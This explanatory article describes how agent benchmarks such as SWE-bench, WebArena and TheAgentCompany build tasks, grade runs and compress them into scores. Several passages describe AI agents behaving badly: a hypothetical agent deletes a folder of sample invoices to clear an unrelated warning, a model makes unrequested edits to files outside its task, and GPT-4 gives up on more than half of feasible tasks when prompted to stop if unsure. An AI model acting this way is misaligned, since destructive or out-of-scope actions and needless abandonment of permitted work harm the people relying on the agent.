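# Agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, WebArena and TheAgentCompany, and what a single score hides

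## What is an agent benchmark, and how does a long run become one number?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well an AI system can do work on a computer by taking actions rather than answering questions. The evaluators place the system in a working environment, such as a code repository, a set of websites or a simulated company, give it a task in ordinary language and let it act over many steps. When it stops, a program checks the result. The three best-known agent benchmarks, SWE-bench, WebArena and TheAgentCompany, date from 2023 and 2024 and cover software repair, the use of websites and office work. Their results are usually published as a single number, the percentage of tasks that succeeded. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, such scores shape decisions about releasing, funding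 and deploying AI systems.

Most earlier tests of language models were more like a written exam. In MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, the model answers each question, evaluators compare the answer with a key, and a wrong answer has no effect on the next question. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this form as having a fixed input, an output that is evaluated once, and an environment that does not change in response to the model.

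In an agent benchmark, the model's own actions decide what it sees next. If it opens the wrong file, it has to reason about the wrong file. If it deletes a file, later searches will not find it. An early mistake can therefore affect every later step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives this as one reason why agents are harder to evaluate.

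### The parts of a test

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text (and often images) and produces text. The model needs other software, called the scaffold, to open a file or click a button. At each turn, the scaffold assembles a prompt from the task description, the list of available tools and the record of the run so far. The model writes a reply, and the scaffold checks whether it contains a command, a final answer or something malformed. If it contains a command, the scaffold runs it and puts the result into the next prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold also determines when to retry after an error, how to shorten the record when it grows too long, and when to stop.

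The model and the scaffold together make up the agent. Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, are elaborate scaffolds. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold, at the other extreme, gives the model little more than a command line.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that researchers use "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms. "Harness" is especially confusing because people also speak of an evaluation harness, which is the infrastructure that starts the agents, records what they do and collects the grades.

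The environment is whatever the agent can observe and change, such as a repository, websites, files or, in some benchmarks, simulated colleagues. A task consists of a starting state of that environment, an instruction and a criterion for success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a successor to SWE-bench, lists the parts of a coding task. The agent gets a written instruction and a container, a sealed software environment that holds the repository as it was before the repair. The agent cannot see the reference solution, the tests, or the program that runs the tests and reads the result.

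A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. In each step of a run, the model produces an action and the environment returns a result. The run ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The trajectory is the complete, ordered record of the run.

A grader determines whether the run succeeded. It may be a set of software tests, a script that inspects a database, or a second language model with a marking guide. In outcome-only scoring, the grader checks only the end state, not how the agent got there. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

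### One bug, two agents

Suppose a small company keeps its invoicing program in a repository of forty files. The program calculates renewal dates by adding one to the year, so it crashes on a customer who signed up on 29 February 2024, because 29 February 2025 does not exist. The agent's instruction includes the customer's complaint and says that such contracts should renew on 28 February. The grader runs two hidden tests. One checks that a contract from 29 February 2024 now renews on 28 February 2025, and the other checks that a contract from 15 March 2024 still renews on 15 March 2025.

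The first agent finishes in six steps. It searches the repository for the function named in the error message, reads the file, writes a three-line script that reproduces the crash, and adds a special case for 29 February. It runs the script again, runs the project's existing tests, sees no failures and stops.

The second agent opens the same file and, without looking closely at the error message, subtracts a day from the new date. The program still crashes, because the line that builds the impossible date runs before the subtraction. The agent tries subtracting twenty-four hours, then writes the same subtraction in a different notation, then moves the brackets, and gets the same error each time. Repeating much the same action after a failure without finding out why it failed is a blind retry. The agent also deletes a folder of sample invoices to get rid of an unrelated warning, and restores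 it from version control a few steps later. Its eleventh edit happens to put the change inside a condition that catches 29 February before the program builds the date. The crash goes away, and the agent stops after thirty-one steps without running the project's tests.

The function now behaves identically in both copies of the repository. The grader runs its two tests on each copy, and both copies pass, so each agent scores 1.

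Gu (2026) notes in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* that two agents may both solve a task and still differ substantially in retries, failed edits, tool calls and tokens, the units of text by which providers bill for model use. Giving both agents the same score is correct, since both repairs work. Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. But the scores don't help someone choose between the two agents for the next bug.

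### From trajectory to leaderboard

Grading starts by setting the trajectory aside and keeping only the end state. For the second agent, that reduces thirty-one steps to a repository with one changed function. The repository doesn't show the order of the agent's actions, so a diagnosis looks the same as a lucky edit. It also doesn't show how many steps, tokens and minutes the agent used, or any damage the agent repaired before it finished, such as the temporary loss of the folder of sample invoices.

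The grader then converts the end state into pass or fail, 1 or 0, so the score doesn't show how nearly the agent succeeded or how severe its failure was. A third agent whose repair handles 29 February correctly but moves every other renewal forward by a day would get 0, and so would a fourth that wipes out the repository's history. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point by comparing an agent that fails through a minor syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch, a separate line of work in the version-control system. These failures pose quite different risks to anyone who might deploy the agent.

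Next comes the average. If y₁ is the result on the first task, y₂ on the second and so on up to N tasks, then

success rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

SWE-bench publishes this figure as "% Resolved". On SWE-bench Verified, its human-screened subset of 500 tasks, an agent that solves 400 scores 80%. The score doesn't show which tasks the agent solved. Two agents at 80% may have as few as 300 solved tasks in common, and one agent's 100 failures may all involve a single kind of problem. Every task also has equal weight, so a one-line correction counts for as much as a change across ten files.

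Most published scores also don't capture variation between runs, because they come from running each task only once. Each result therefore depends partly on chance. Perhaps the second agent would find the right edit in only three runs out of ten. If the scored run is one of those three, a 1 goes into the average, just as it would for an agent that succeeds every time. Evaluators who repeat their runs can report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all k do.

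Finally, the average goes into a leaderboard. One well-labelled entry, from results Dan and colleagues published in October 2026, gives the model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5), its effort setting ("xhigh", which governs how much reasoning the model does), the scaffold (Claude Code), the score (99.4% of 642 tasks) and a 95% confidence interval (98.4% to 99.8%). The score summarizes 642 runs of up to fifty minutes each, of which four failed. Entries often give much less detail. Zhang and colleagues complain that the usual practice is to report one number for each model and benchmark and to credit it to the model. NIST, the US standards agency, warns more generally in AI 800-3 that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rest on implicit assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

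### Why the score belongs to the model and the scaffold together

Leaving out the scaffold's name can change what a score means. The second agent's result could have been different with the same model. A twenty-step limit in its scaffold might have ended the run before the eleventh edit, for a score of 0. A scaffold that detected the repeated edits and prompted the model to reread the error message might have ended the run in ten steps. The model chooses actions based on the information it receives, but the scaffold determines that information, the available actions, and how long the run can last. The grader has access only to the combined result. Anthropic describes evaluating an agent as evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

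Studies differ on how much the scaffold changes the score. Zhang and colleagues tested three models of similar strength in three scaffolds, running each combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks. The improved one compressed the context, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The full one added self-checking at every step, detection of repeated actions and rollback to an earlier state.

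| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model comes first under one of the three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moves a given model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model within a scaffold moves the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The design favours this outcome, because the researchers picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard and deliberately made the weakest scaffold weak. Some of the reversals also depend on very small differences. Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle column is one success in two hundred runs.

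Dan and colleagues found much smaller differences when they compared three existing scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, on all 642 of their tasks. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for the model GLM-5.3 and 1.7 points apart for Kimi K3. The gap reached 7.5 points only for Inkling, a weaker model. Across all runs, the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a task was solved, the model for 2.7% and the task itself for 32%. However, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task under mini-SWE-agent as under Pi.

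These results can be reconciled. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks under every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have prevented few failures, and none of the three scaffolds was a deliberately stripped-down version of another. A scaffold probably matters most when it lacks something the model needs and the tasks are still hard for that model.

Nor is there a fixed bonus for a good scaffold that a reader could subtract. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, includes four models that its makers tested in both Claude Code and Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently the better one. Hardy and colleagues worked out what such dependence does to rankings, using 29,923 runs from nine benchmarks. Their measure, reliability, lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked.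 For a ranking of models on n tasks in s scaffolds it is

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/s + E/(n × s))

where M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T the variance from models suiting particular tasks, S the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and E everything else. A larger n shrinks T/n and E/(n × s) but leaves S/s as it was. A benchmark with few scaffolds therefore runs into a ceiling that extra tasks cannot lift. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, the ranking of models had a reliability of 0.148, and an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ran from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models, and from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model and scaffold as a pair. The same leaderboard can be a dependable guide to which complete agent did better and a poor guide to which model is stronger.

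One remedy is to hold the scaffold constant. SWE-bench's maintainers run a separate leaderboard, Bash Only, on which every model uses the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so differences in score cannot come from the scaffold. The leaderboard still ranks models only under that one scaffold, a limit that Zhang and colleagues note for any such arrangement.

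## How does SWE-bench test an agent, and what does its score measure?

The bugs in SWE-bench come from real software, unlike the invoicing bug. On GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, a user who finds a fault or wants a feature opens an "issue" describing it. A programmer who has a solution submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Good pull requests often include tests of the new behaviour. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such pull requests into problems for an agent to solve. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the change, and the benchmark runs the programmer's own tests to check the agent's solution.

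### From pull request to task

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the algebra system SymPy. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the human fix, and kept a task only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also tried to drop tasks whose tests call a function that the fix introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that some of these got through. The final benchmark had 2,294 tasks.

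This way of choosing tasks limits what the score can measure. Every task is a problem that someone considered worth fixing, managed to fix and wrote a test for. The benchmark therefore excludes faults that no one could diagnose and requests that the maintainers rejected. It also weights projects very unequally. Django supplies 850 tasks and SymPy 386, which together account for 54% of the score, while the web framework Flask supplies 11.

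Much of the work in a repair is finding the lines to change. An average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests, and the median repair changes about 15 lines in a single function.

The agent receives the repository and the text of the issue, including any comments posted before work on the repair began. It doesn't receive the repair or the tests, and it can't ask the person who reported the problem what they meant. Its answer is a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. SWE-bench doesn't prescribe how the agent produces the patch, so each evaluator has to choose a scaffold and a set of limits. In *SWE-bench Verified*, for instance, the research group Epoch AI describes giving the agent a command line, file-editing tools and a large token budget. The group also blocks network access and deletes all version history from after the issue,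 because that history contains the human repair.

### How the tests decide

The grader uses two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the human repair and pass after it, so they check whether the agent fixed the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the repair, so they check whether the agent broke something that used to work. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

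The grader restores the original repository, installs the software, adds the hidden tests and applies the agent's patch. If the patch is malformed, the grader automatically tries once to correct its format. It then runs the tests and reads the log. The result yᵢ for task i is 1 if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes, and 0 otherwise. A test missing from the log counts as a failure.

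One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from comments in source code. A Sphinx extension called Napoleon has a setting, `napoleon_use_param`, that changes how it lays out a function's parameters. A user reported that Napoleon formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when this setting is on. The issue included code to reproduce the error and pointed to the suspect lines.

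Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for the purpose, along with the full text of the files that the human repair had changed. SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. The human repair checks the setting first, as Napoleon's function for ordinary parameters already did. One of the hidden tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. The patch failed that test, so it scored 0. It would probably have satisfied the user who complained, but it would have produced the wrong output for anyone with the setting off.

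An empty patch would also have scored 0. The headline percentage counts all failures alike, but in an appendix Jimenez and colleagues separated patches that fix the issue but break something else from patches that fix part of it, change nothing or only do damage. Most of the failed patches in their experiments did not make any fail-to-pass test pass, and 60% to 70% of those did no damage either.

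Passing can also be weak evidence that the issue is fixed, because about 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check the fix.

### Verified, Pro and the other variants

The full benchmark was expensive to run, so its makers also released SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 more self-contained tasks. More seriously, some of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI found tests that rejected correct repairs, issues too vague to have one right answer, and tests that failed because of how the evaluator had set up the computer. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The score on this subset became the standard coding figure in announcements of new models.

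Many of the tasks in Verified are easy by professional standards. Of the 500, 161 need a change of only one or two lines, according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). In one Django task, the program wrongly accepts usernames that end in a line break, and the human repair replaces one end-of-text symbol in each of two lines. Evaluators don't always run all 500 tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Epoch AI itself uses 484, mostly because some tasks won't run reliably on the evaluator's machines.

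SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is meant to be harder and less exposed to contamination. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can run the tasks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from startups | Scale AI publishes only the results |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source projects | Scale AI keeps them for checking later whether developers have tuned their agents to the public part |

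Outsiders can run only the public part of SWE-bench Pro, so a score from a model's developer normally covers 731 of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks. Deng and colleagues left out repairs of ten lines or fewer, and the average repair changes 107 lines across four files. No repository supplies more than 100 tasks.

Pro also gives the agent more information than the original does. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements that matches the tests and, where necessary, specified the function names that the tests use. This prevents many unfair failures, but it also removes much of the ambiguity that a programmer would normally have to resolve. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect the ability to carry out a well-specified change. An agent could therefore do well on Pro and still be poor at working out what change a vague bug report requires.

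Among the other variants, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages (*SWE-Replay*, 2026), and SWE-bench Multimodal adds screenshots and design drawings to the issues. SWE-rebench, a "live" version, continuously collects new tasks from GitHub, so they are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data (*SWE-at-Scale*, 2026).

### From 2% to 95%

The first SWE-bench scores came from language models working without an agent setup. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues gave each model a single prompt containing the issue and some files picked out by a keyword search. The model had to write the patch in one reply, without running anything. Claude 2 scored highest, at 1.96%. Scores were low partly because of the search, which in one configuration missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the tasks, or 110.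 Under the same conditions, the larger SWE-Llama model solved 91 tasks, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of those, so the two fairly similar totals came from quite different sets of tasks.

Much of the next jump in scores came from the scaffold. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let the model search the repository, read files a hundred lines at a time, edit them and run code. It also rejected edits that contained syntax errors and prompted the model to try again. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the full benchmark in SWE-agent, up from 1.31% with a single prompt. On the 300 Lite tasks, the same model scored 2.67% with a single prompt, 11% with a plain command line and 18% in SWE-agent. Just over half of that gain therefore came from letting the model act through a command line, and the rest from tools designed for it.

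| Date | Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Original | Claude 2 | None (single prompt) | 1.96% |
| 2024 | Original | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | 12.47% |
| 2025 | Pro, public | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent | 43.6% |
| 2025 | Pro, commercial | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-agent | 17.8% |
| April 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | Not named | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | Not named | 95.5% |
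| June 2026 | Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Not named | 80.3% |
| September 2026 | Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | Not named | 81.2% |

The best score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores because of faulty tests and contamination. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached 93.9%. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) dates that model's system card, the developer's report on its tests, to April 7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also gives the 93.9% figure, alongside the 95.5% for Mythos 5. The Pro score of 81.2% comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which no longer lists Verified.

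Anthropic says it ran Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 at maximum effort and averaged the results of five trials, which reduces the effect of chance on the score. It does not name the scaffold it used for the Verified and Pro scores, though the June card names mini-SWE-agent as the scaffold for a different coding benchmark.

On Pro, that omission could matter. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the public tasks. In Terminus-2, a scaffold that provides only a command line, the full model scored 50.5% and the nano version 37.4%, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, they scored 54.7% and 52.1%. The gap between the two models was therefore 13 points in Terminus-2 but less than 3 in Codex. The developer's scaffold doesn't always give the higher score, however. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2,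 while Anthropic had reported 53.4%.

The rise in SWE-bench scores from 2% to 95% reflects a great improvement in what agents can do, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Models without tools scored 2% on 2,294 unscreened tasks, while a full agent scored 95% on 500 screened tasks whose solutions had been public for years.

SWE-bench scores are also getting close to the maximum. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its newest model, has no SWE-bench result. Its coding benchmarks are FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%, and FrontierSWE v2, where it scores 69.9%.

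### What a resolved task leaves open

A task counts as resolved when the agent's patch makes a particular set of tests pass. The code has to work when the grader runs it, but the agent may solve the problem quite differently from the human programmer. The tests check behaviour, while a maintainer deciding whether to merge a pull request also looks at the code.

Jimenez and colleagues warned about this from the start. The patches they examined in 2023 tended to use primitive Python and ignore helpful functions elsewhere in the project. Claude 2's patches averaged 20 lines, compared with 44 for the human fixes for the same issues. Today's models may write much better code, but a SWE-bench score doesn't measure that, because the grader gives no credit for readability.

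FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, shows that a patch can be correct but still unacceptable. It combines hidden tests with criteria for code quality, and it fails any patch that changes a file outside the scope of the task, even if the change is helpful. When Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 at increasing levels of effort, the model met the correctness criteria more often, but its overall score peaked at medium effort. At higher levels it made more small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file or editing a documentation page. SWE-bench doesn't penalise such changes unless they break a test, though a human reviewer would have to read them all.

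SWE-bench also doesn't measure how hard a patch will be to maintain, because scoring ends when the tests finish. Many of the human repairs that Jimenez and colleagues studied restructured the surrounding code to prevent future problems. An agent that does the same gets a score of 1 if its patch passes the tests, but so does an agent that passes them by adding a special case the next programmer will have to untangle.

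## How do WebArena and TheAgentCompany test agents on websites and office work?

An agent can do a whole SWE-bench task in a code repository from the command line. Much other work on a computer happens on websites, where a person has to find the right page, read it, and use its buttons and forms. WebArena, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023, tests agents on this kind of work. TheAgentCompany, which several of the same people released in December 2024, gives the agent an office job, with files, a terminal and colleagues to ask. SWE-bench could reuse tests that programmers had already written, but nobody writes tests for posting on a forum or arranging a meeting, so WebArena and TheAgentCompany had to define success for each task.

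### WebArena's websites and tasks

Tests on live websites are hard to repeat because the content keeps changing, and many sites use CAPTCHAs to block automated visitors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by hosting their own websites for *WebArena*. They reviewed about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and chose the four most prominent kinds of site: online shops, discussion forums, sites for developing software together, and systems for managing a website's content.

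The sites run on open-source software. According to *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the shop uses Magento, the Reddit-like forum uses Postmill, and the software site is a working copy of GitLab. The environment also includes a store administration panel, a copy of Wikipedia and a map. Zhou and colleagues filled the sites with data from their real counterparts. On each site the agent acts as a particular user with a set of permissions and a history, so a request such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo" has an answer.

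At each step, the agent receives the current page's address and content, along with a list of open tabs. The scaffold can present the content as raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the page's text and controls. Every element in the outline can have a number. If the "Add to Cart" button is number 1582, the agent presses it by writing `click [1582]`. It can also type, scroll, hover, press key combinations, switch tabs, and go directly to an address.

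WebArena has 812 tasks, which Zhou and colleagues produced from 241 templates. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and each pair of sites makes a different task. Each template yields 3.3 tasks on average, so 812 overstates how many kinds of work the score covers. Tasks from the same template can still differ a good deal in difficulty. Copying one named repository on GitLab takes a few clicks, while copying every repository that belongs to Facebook means repeating this many times. Zhou and colleagues analyzed consistency on 61 templates and found that GPT-4 solved every version of only four.

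### How the graders check an answer or a forum post

For tasks that require the agent to find information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways. An exact match suits a question with a single short answer, such as the name of the customer with the most cancelled orders. A looser check only requires the answer to contain certain text, such as "Sean Miller" and his email address when the agent has to find the customer behind a phone number. Where the format could vary more, a language model (GPT-4 in the original set-up) judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. It can accept "2:58" for a walking time that the reference gives as "2h58min".

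In other tasks, the agent must reach a page or change something on a site. A small program grades these tasks. It finds the relevant part of the site by querying the database, sending a request to the site's software or reading the page itself, then checks that part for the required content.

In one such task, the agent has to post a question on the forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". It might open the list of communities, choose the one for New York, open the submission form, type "Do I need a car in NYC?" and submit it. The grader finds the address of the user's latest post and checks that it contains "/f/nyc", which marks the New York community. It then opens the post and checks that the text contains "a car in NYC". Both checks succeed, so the agent scores 1.

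A post asking "Is it worth owning a car in New York?" would score 0 because the required phrase is missing, although its meaning is clear. An agent that posted in the wrong community and then again in the right one would score 1, because the grader checks only the latest post. The first post would stay on the forum. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that WebArena keeps such changes from one task to the next, so an agent's actions in one task can affect its result in another.

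WebArena also includes impossible tasks, which the agent should report as impossible. One asks for the shop's contact number, which appears nowhere on the site. The published percentages correspond to 36 such tasks, so an agent that declared every task impossible would score about 4.4%. That is higher than the scores of several early models on Steel.dev's *WebArena*, a company-run leaderboard that lists Llama 3 8B at 3.3%.

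### From 14% to 76% on WebArena

In 2023, the best GPT-4 agent solved 14.41% of WebArena's tasks. Zhou and colleagues also asked five computer science graduate students to do one task from each of 170 templates. The students succeeded on 78.24%, taking 110 seconds per task on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, leaving out part of the answer or not quite finishing the job. The human figure therefore reflects how carefully five people worked, and an agent could score higher.

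The GPT-4 figure depended on one instruction in the prompt. In an earlier configuration, Zhou and colleagues told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 correctly rejected 28 of the 36 impossible tasks, compared with 16 without it. But it also gave up on more than half of the possible tasks and solved only 67 of them, compared with 101 without the instruction. The real difference was that the agent gave up much more readily with the instruction, but its overall score of 11.70% would suggest only that it was slightly weaker.

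The best-documented recent result comes from a team at the Japanese company NEC. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026), in *cotomi Act*, reported 75.7% on all 812 tasks in May 2026. They compare it with earlier systems, most of which received hints about how to get around the particular sites:

| System | Hints about the sites | Success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent (2023) | No | 14.41% |
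| SteP | Yes | 33.5% |
| OpenAI Operator | Yes | 58.1% |
| CUGA | Yes | 61.7% |
| OpAgent | Yes | 71.6% |
| cotomi Act (2026) | No, only the expected answer format | 75.7% |

cotomi Act's score is unusually well supported because three people checked every automatic judgment by hand. That matters on this benchmark. When Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed the failures of a GPT-5.5 agent on a 165-task subset, its success rate rose from 30.9% to 38.2%.

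On the tasks that the students had attempted, cotomi Act scored 80.4%, against the published human figure of 78.2%. Oyamada and colleagues count 179 tasks in this subset, though Zhou and colleagues describe 170. With 179 tasks, the agent's lead is four tasks. The agent's results were also checked by hand, while the human figure was taken from the 2023 paper. The two-point lead therefore shows only that the agent was about as successful as the students.

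Other systems came close. Steel.dev lists WebTactix, which uses the model DeepSeek v3.2, at 74.3%. After a manual check of the reference answers, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives 73.6% for its own agent, 71.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 69.5% for GPT-5.5. Because different teams make different corrections, a gap of one or two points can't show which system is better.

The same model can get very different scores in different set-ups. GPT-5.5 scored 69.5% in the Qwen team's set-up and at most 38.2% in Gan and colleagues' audit, even after human correction. The audit used a subset of the tasks, a different scaffold and a limit of 25 steps, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

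Other experiments test the effect of the interface between the model and the website. They use WebArena-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark with audited tasks and reference answers. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), its graders follow fixed rules, so they score the same output the same way every time. Oyamada and colleagues tested the model Gemma 4 31B on 82 WebArena-Verified tasks. Its success rate was 40.6% when they gave it the full outline of each page, and rose to 53.3% when they added short sentences describing what had changed since the last action, such as the appearance of a "Submit" button.

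Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Web$hell*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna with four interfaces. The model scored lowest, 26.4%, with an interface designed for web research, which saves cleaned-up text and often loses the buttons and forms. It scored 57.5% and 57.8% with two interfaces that preserved more of the page, and 67.9% with Kim and colleagues' own, which keeps each control together with its label and reports the effect of every action. Even if the research interface is excluded as an unfair comparison, a better view of the page raised the model's score by about ten points.

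Kerboua and colleagues' WebArena-Pro, released in November 2026, tests the newest models on 300 tasks across 20 websites, including a chat service, an accounting tool and a flight search. Each task has its own template, and the sites reset before every task. GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code tied for the highest score, 62.3%. The tasks are new and 79 of them require information from audio or video, so this score doesn't mean that agents have become worse since May.

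### TheAgentCompany's simulated office

WebArena's creators based its tasks on their own browsing. In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) criticize this method because it favours what computer science academics do online and ignores how important or time-consuming a task is. They started instead from O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the tasks they involve. For each occupation, they multiplied the number of workers by the median salary to estimate the total value of the work. They then excluded jobs that require physical labour, such as nursing, and chose a software company as the setting because it brings together many of the remaining jobs.

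TheAgentCompany has 175 tasks, which 20 people spent about 3,000 hours creating. Software engineering accounts for 69 of them, human resources for 29 and project management for 28. The rest cover administration, data science, finance and a few other kinds of work. Xu and colleagues caution that the tasks are far from a complete list of what people in these occupations do, so a score can't show whether an agent could take over a job.

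The agent has its own computer with a browser, a code editor and a terminal. It can also use the company's internal websites, which run on four open-source services. GitLab holds the code and technical documentation. ownCloud stores files and lets people edit documents and spreadsheets in the browser. Plane tracks who is working on what. RocketChat is the company's messaging service, and 79 of the tasks require it.

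A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the published experiments, simulates each of the 17 colleagues on RocketChat, using a profile that specifies a name, role and responsibilities. In one task, the agent has to arrange a meeting between two colleagues, but the instruction doesn't include their availability. When asked, Emily Zhou replies that she is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang that he is free only on Thursday. The agent has to work out that Thursday is the only possible day, propose a time and get both of them to agree.

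### Checkpoints and partial credit

An agent may get only some parts of a task this long right, so Xu and colleagues divide each task into checkpoints, each worth a number of points. In one software task, the agent has to install a database called JanusGraph. Downloading the code is worth one point, building the program is worth three, and getting the server to run is worth two. Building earns the most because the agent has to discover that it must change a configuration file first.

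Simple programs grade most checkpoints. In 51 tasks, a language model helps judge things that a program can't easily check, such as whether a report is clear and complete.

The benchmark calculates two results for each task. The full completion score, S_full, is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Its average over all tasks is the success rate. The partial completion score is

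S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

On a task worth four points, an agent that earns three scores 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375, and an agent that earns all four scores 0.5 × 4/4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0. Each of the first three points adds 0.125, and the last adds 0.625. An unfinished task always scores less than 0.5, however many checkpoints it has. Xu and colleagues chose this rule to reward progress while keeping a strong incentive to finish.

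In a longer example from the paper, the agent helps to manage a two-week block of work on a software project. It moves the unfinished items to the next block (2 points out of 2) and notifies the people responsible (1 out of 1). It downloads the code but fails to measure how much of it the tests cover (1 out of 2). It never shares a summary report (0 out of 2) or revises the report in response to feedback (0 out of 1). It earns four of the eight points and a partial score of 0.25. Under outcome-only scoring it would get 0, the same as an agent that did nothing.

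Checkpoints can also depend on how the agent did the work. In a finance task, the agent has to complete part of a US tax form using the company's records. Correct answers to all 16 questions earn five points, and contacting David Wong about two ambiguous questions earns another three. An agent that guessed both answers correctly without asking would have a perfect form but a partial score of only 0.3125. This departs from Anthropic's advice to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. The departure is reasonable here, since an employee who guesses on a tax form is risking the company's money even when the guess is right. But it means that a failure on TheAgentCompany doesn't always indicate a wrong result.

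### The 2025 results

In the results Xu and colleagues revised in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, completing 53 of the 175 tasks (30.3%) with an average partial score of 39.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed, completing 26.3% with an average partial score of 36.4%, and GPT-4o completed 8.6%. The comparison is not entirely between models, because the top two ran in a newer version of the OpenHands scaffold than most of the others. In a different scaffold, OWL RolePlay, GPT-4o completed only 4.0% of the tasks, even with help from a second model.

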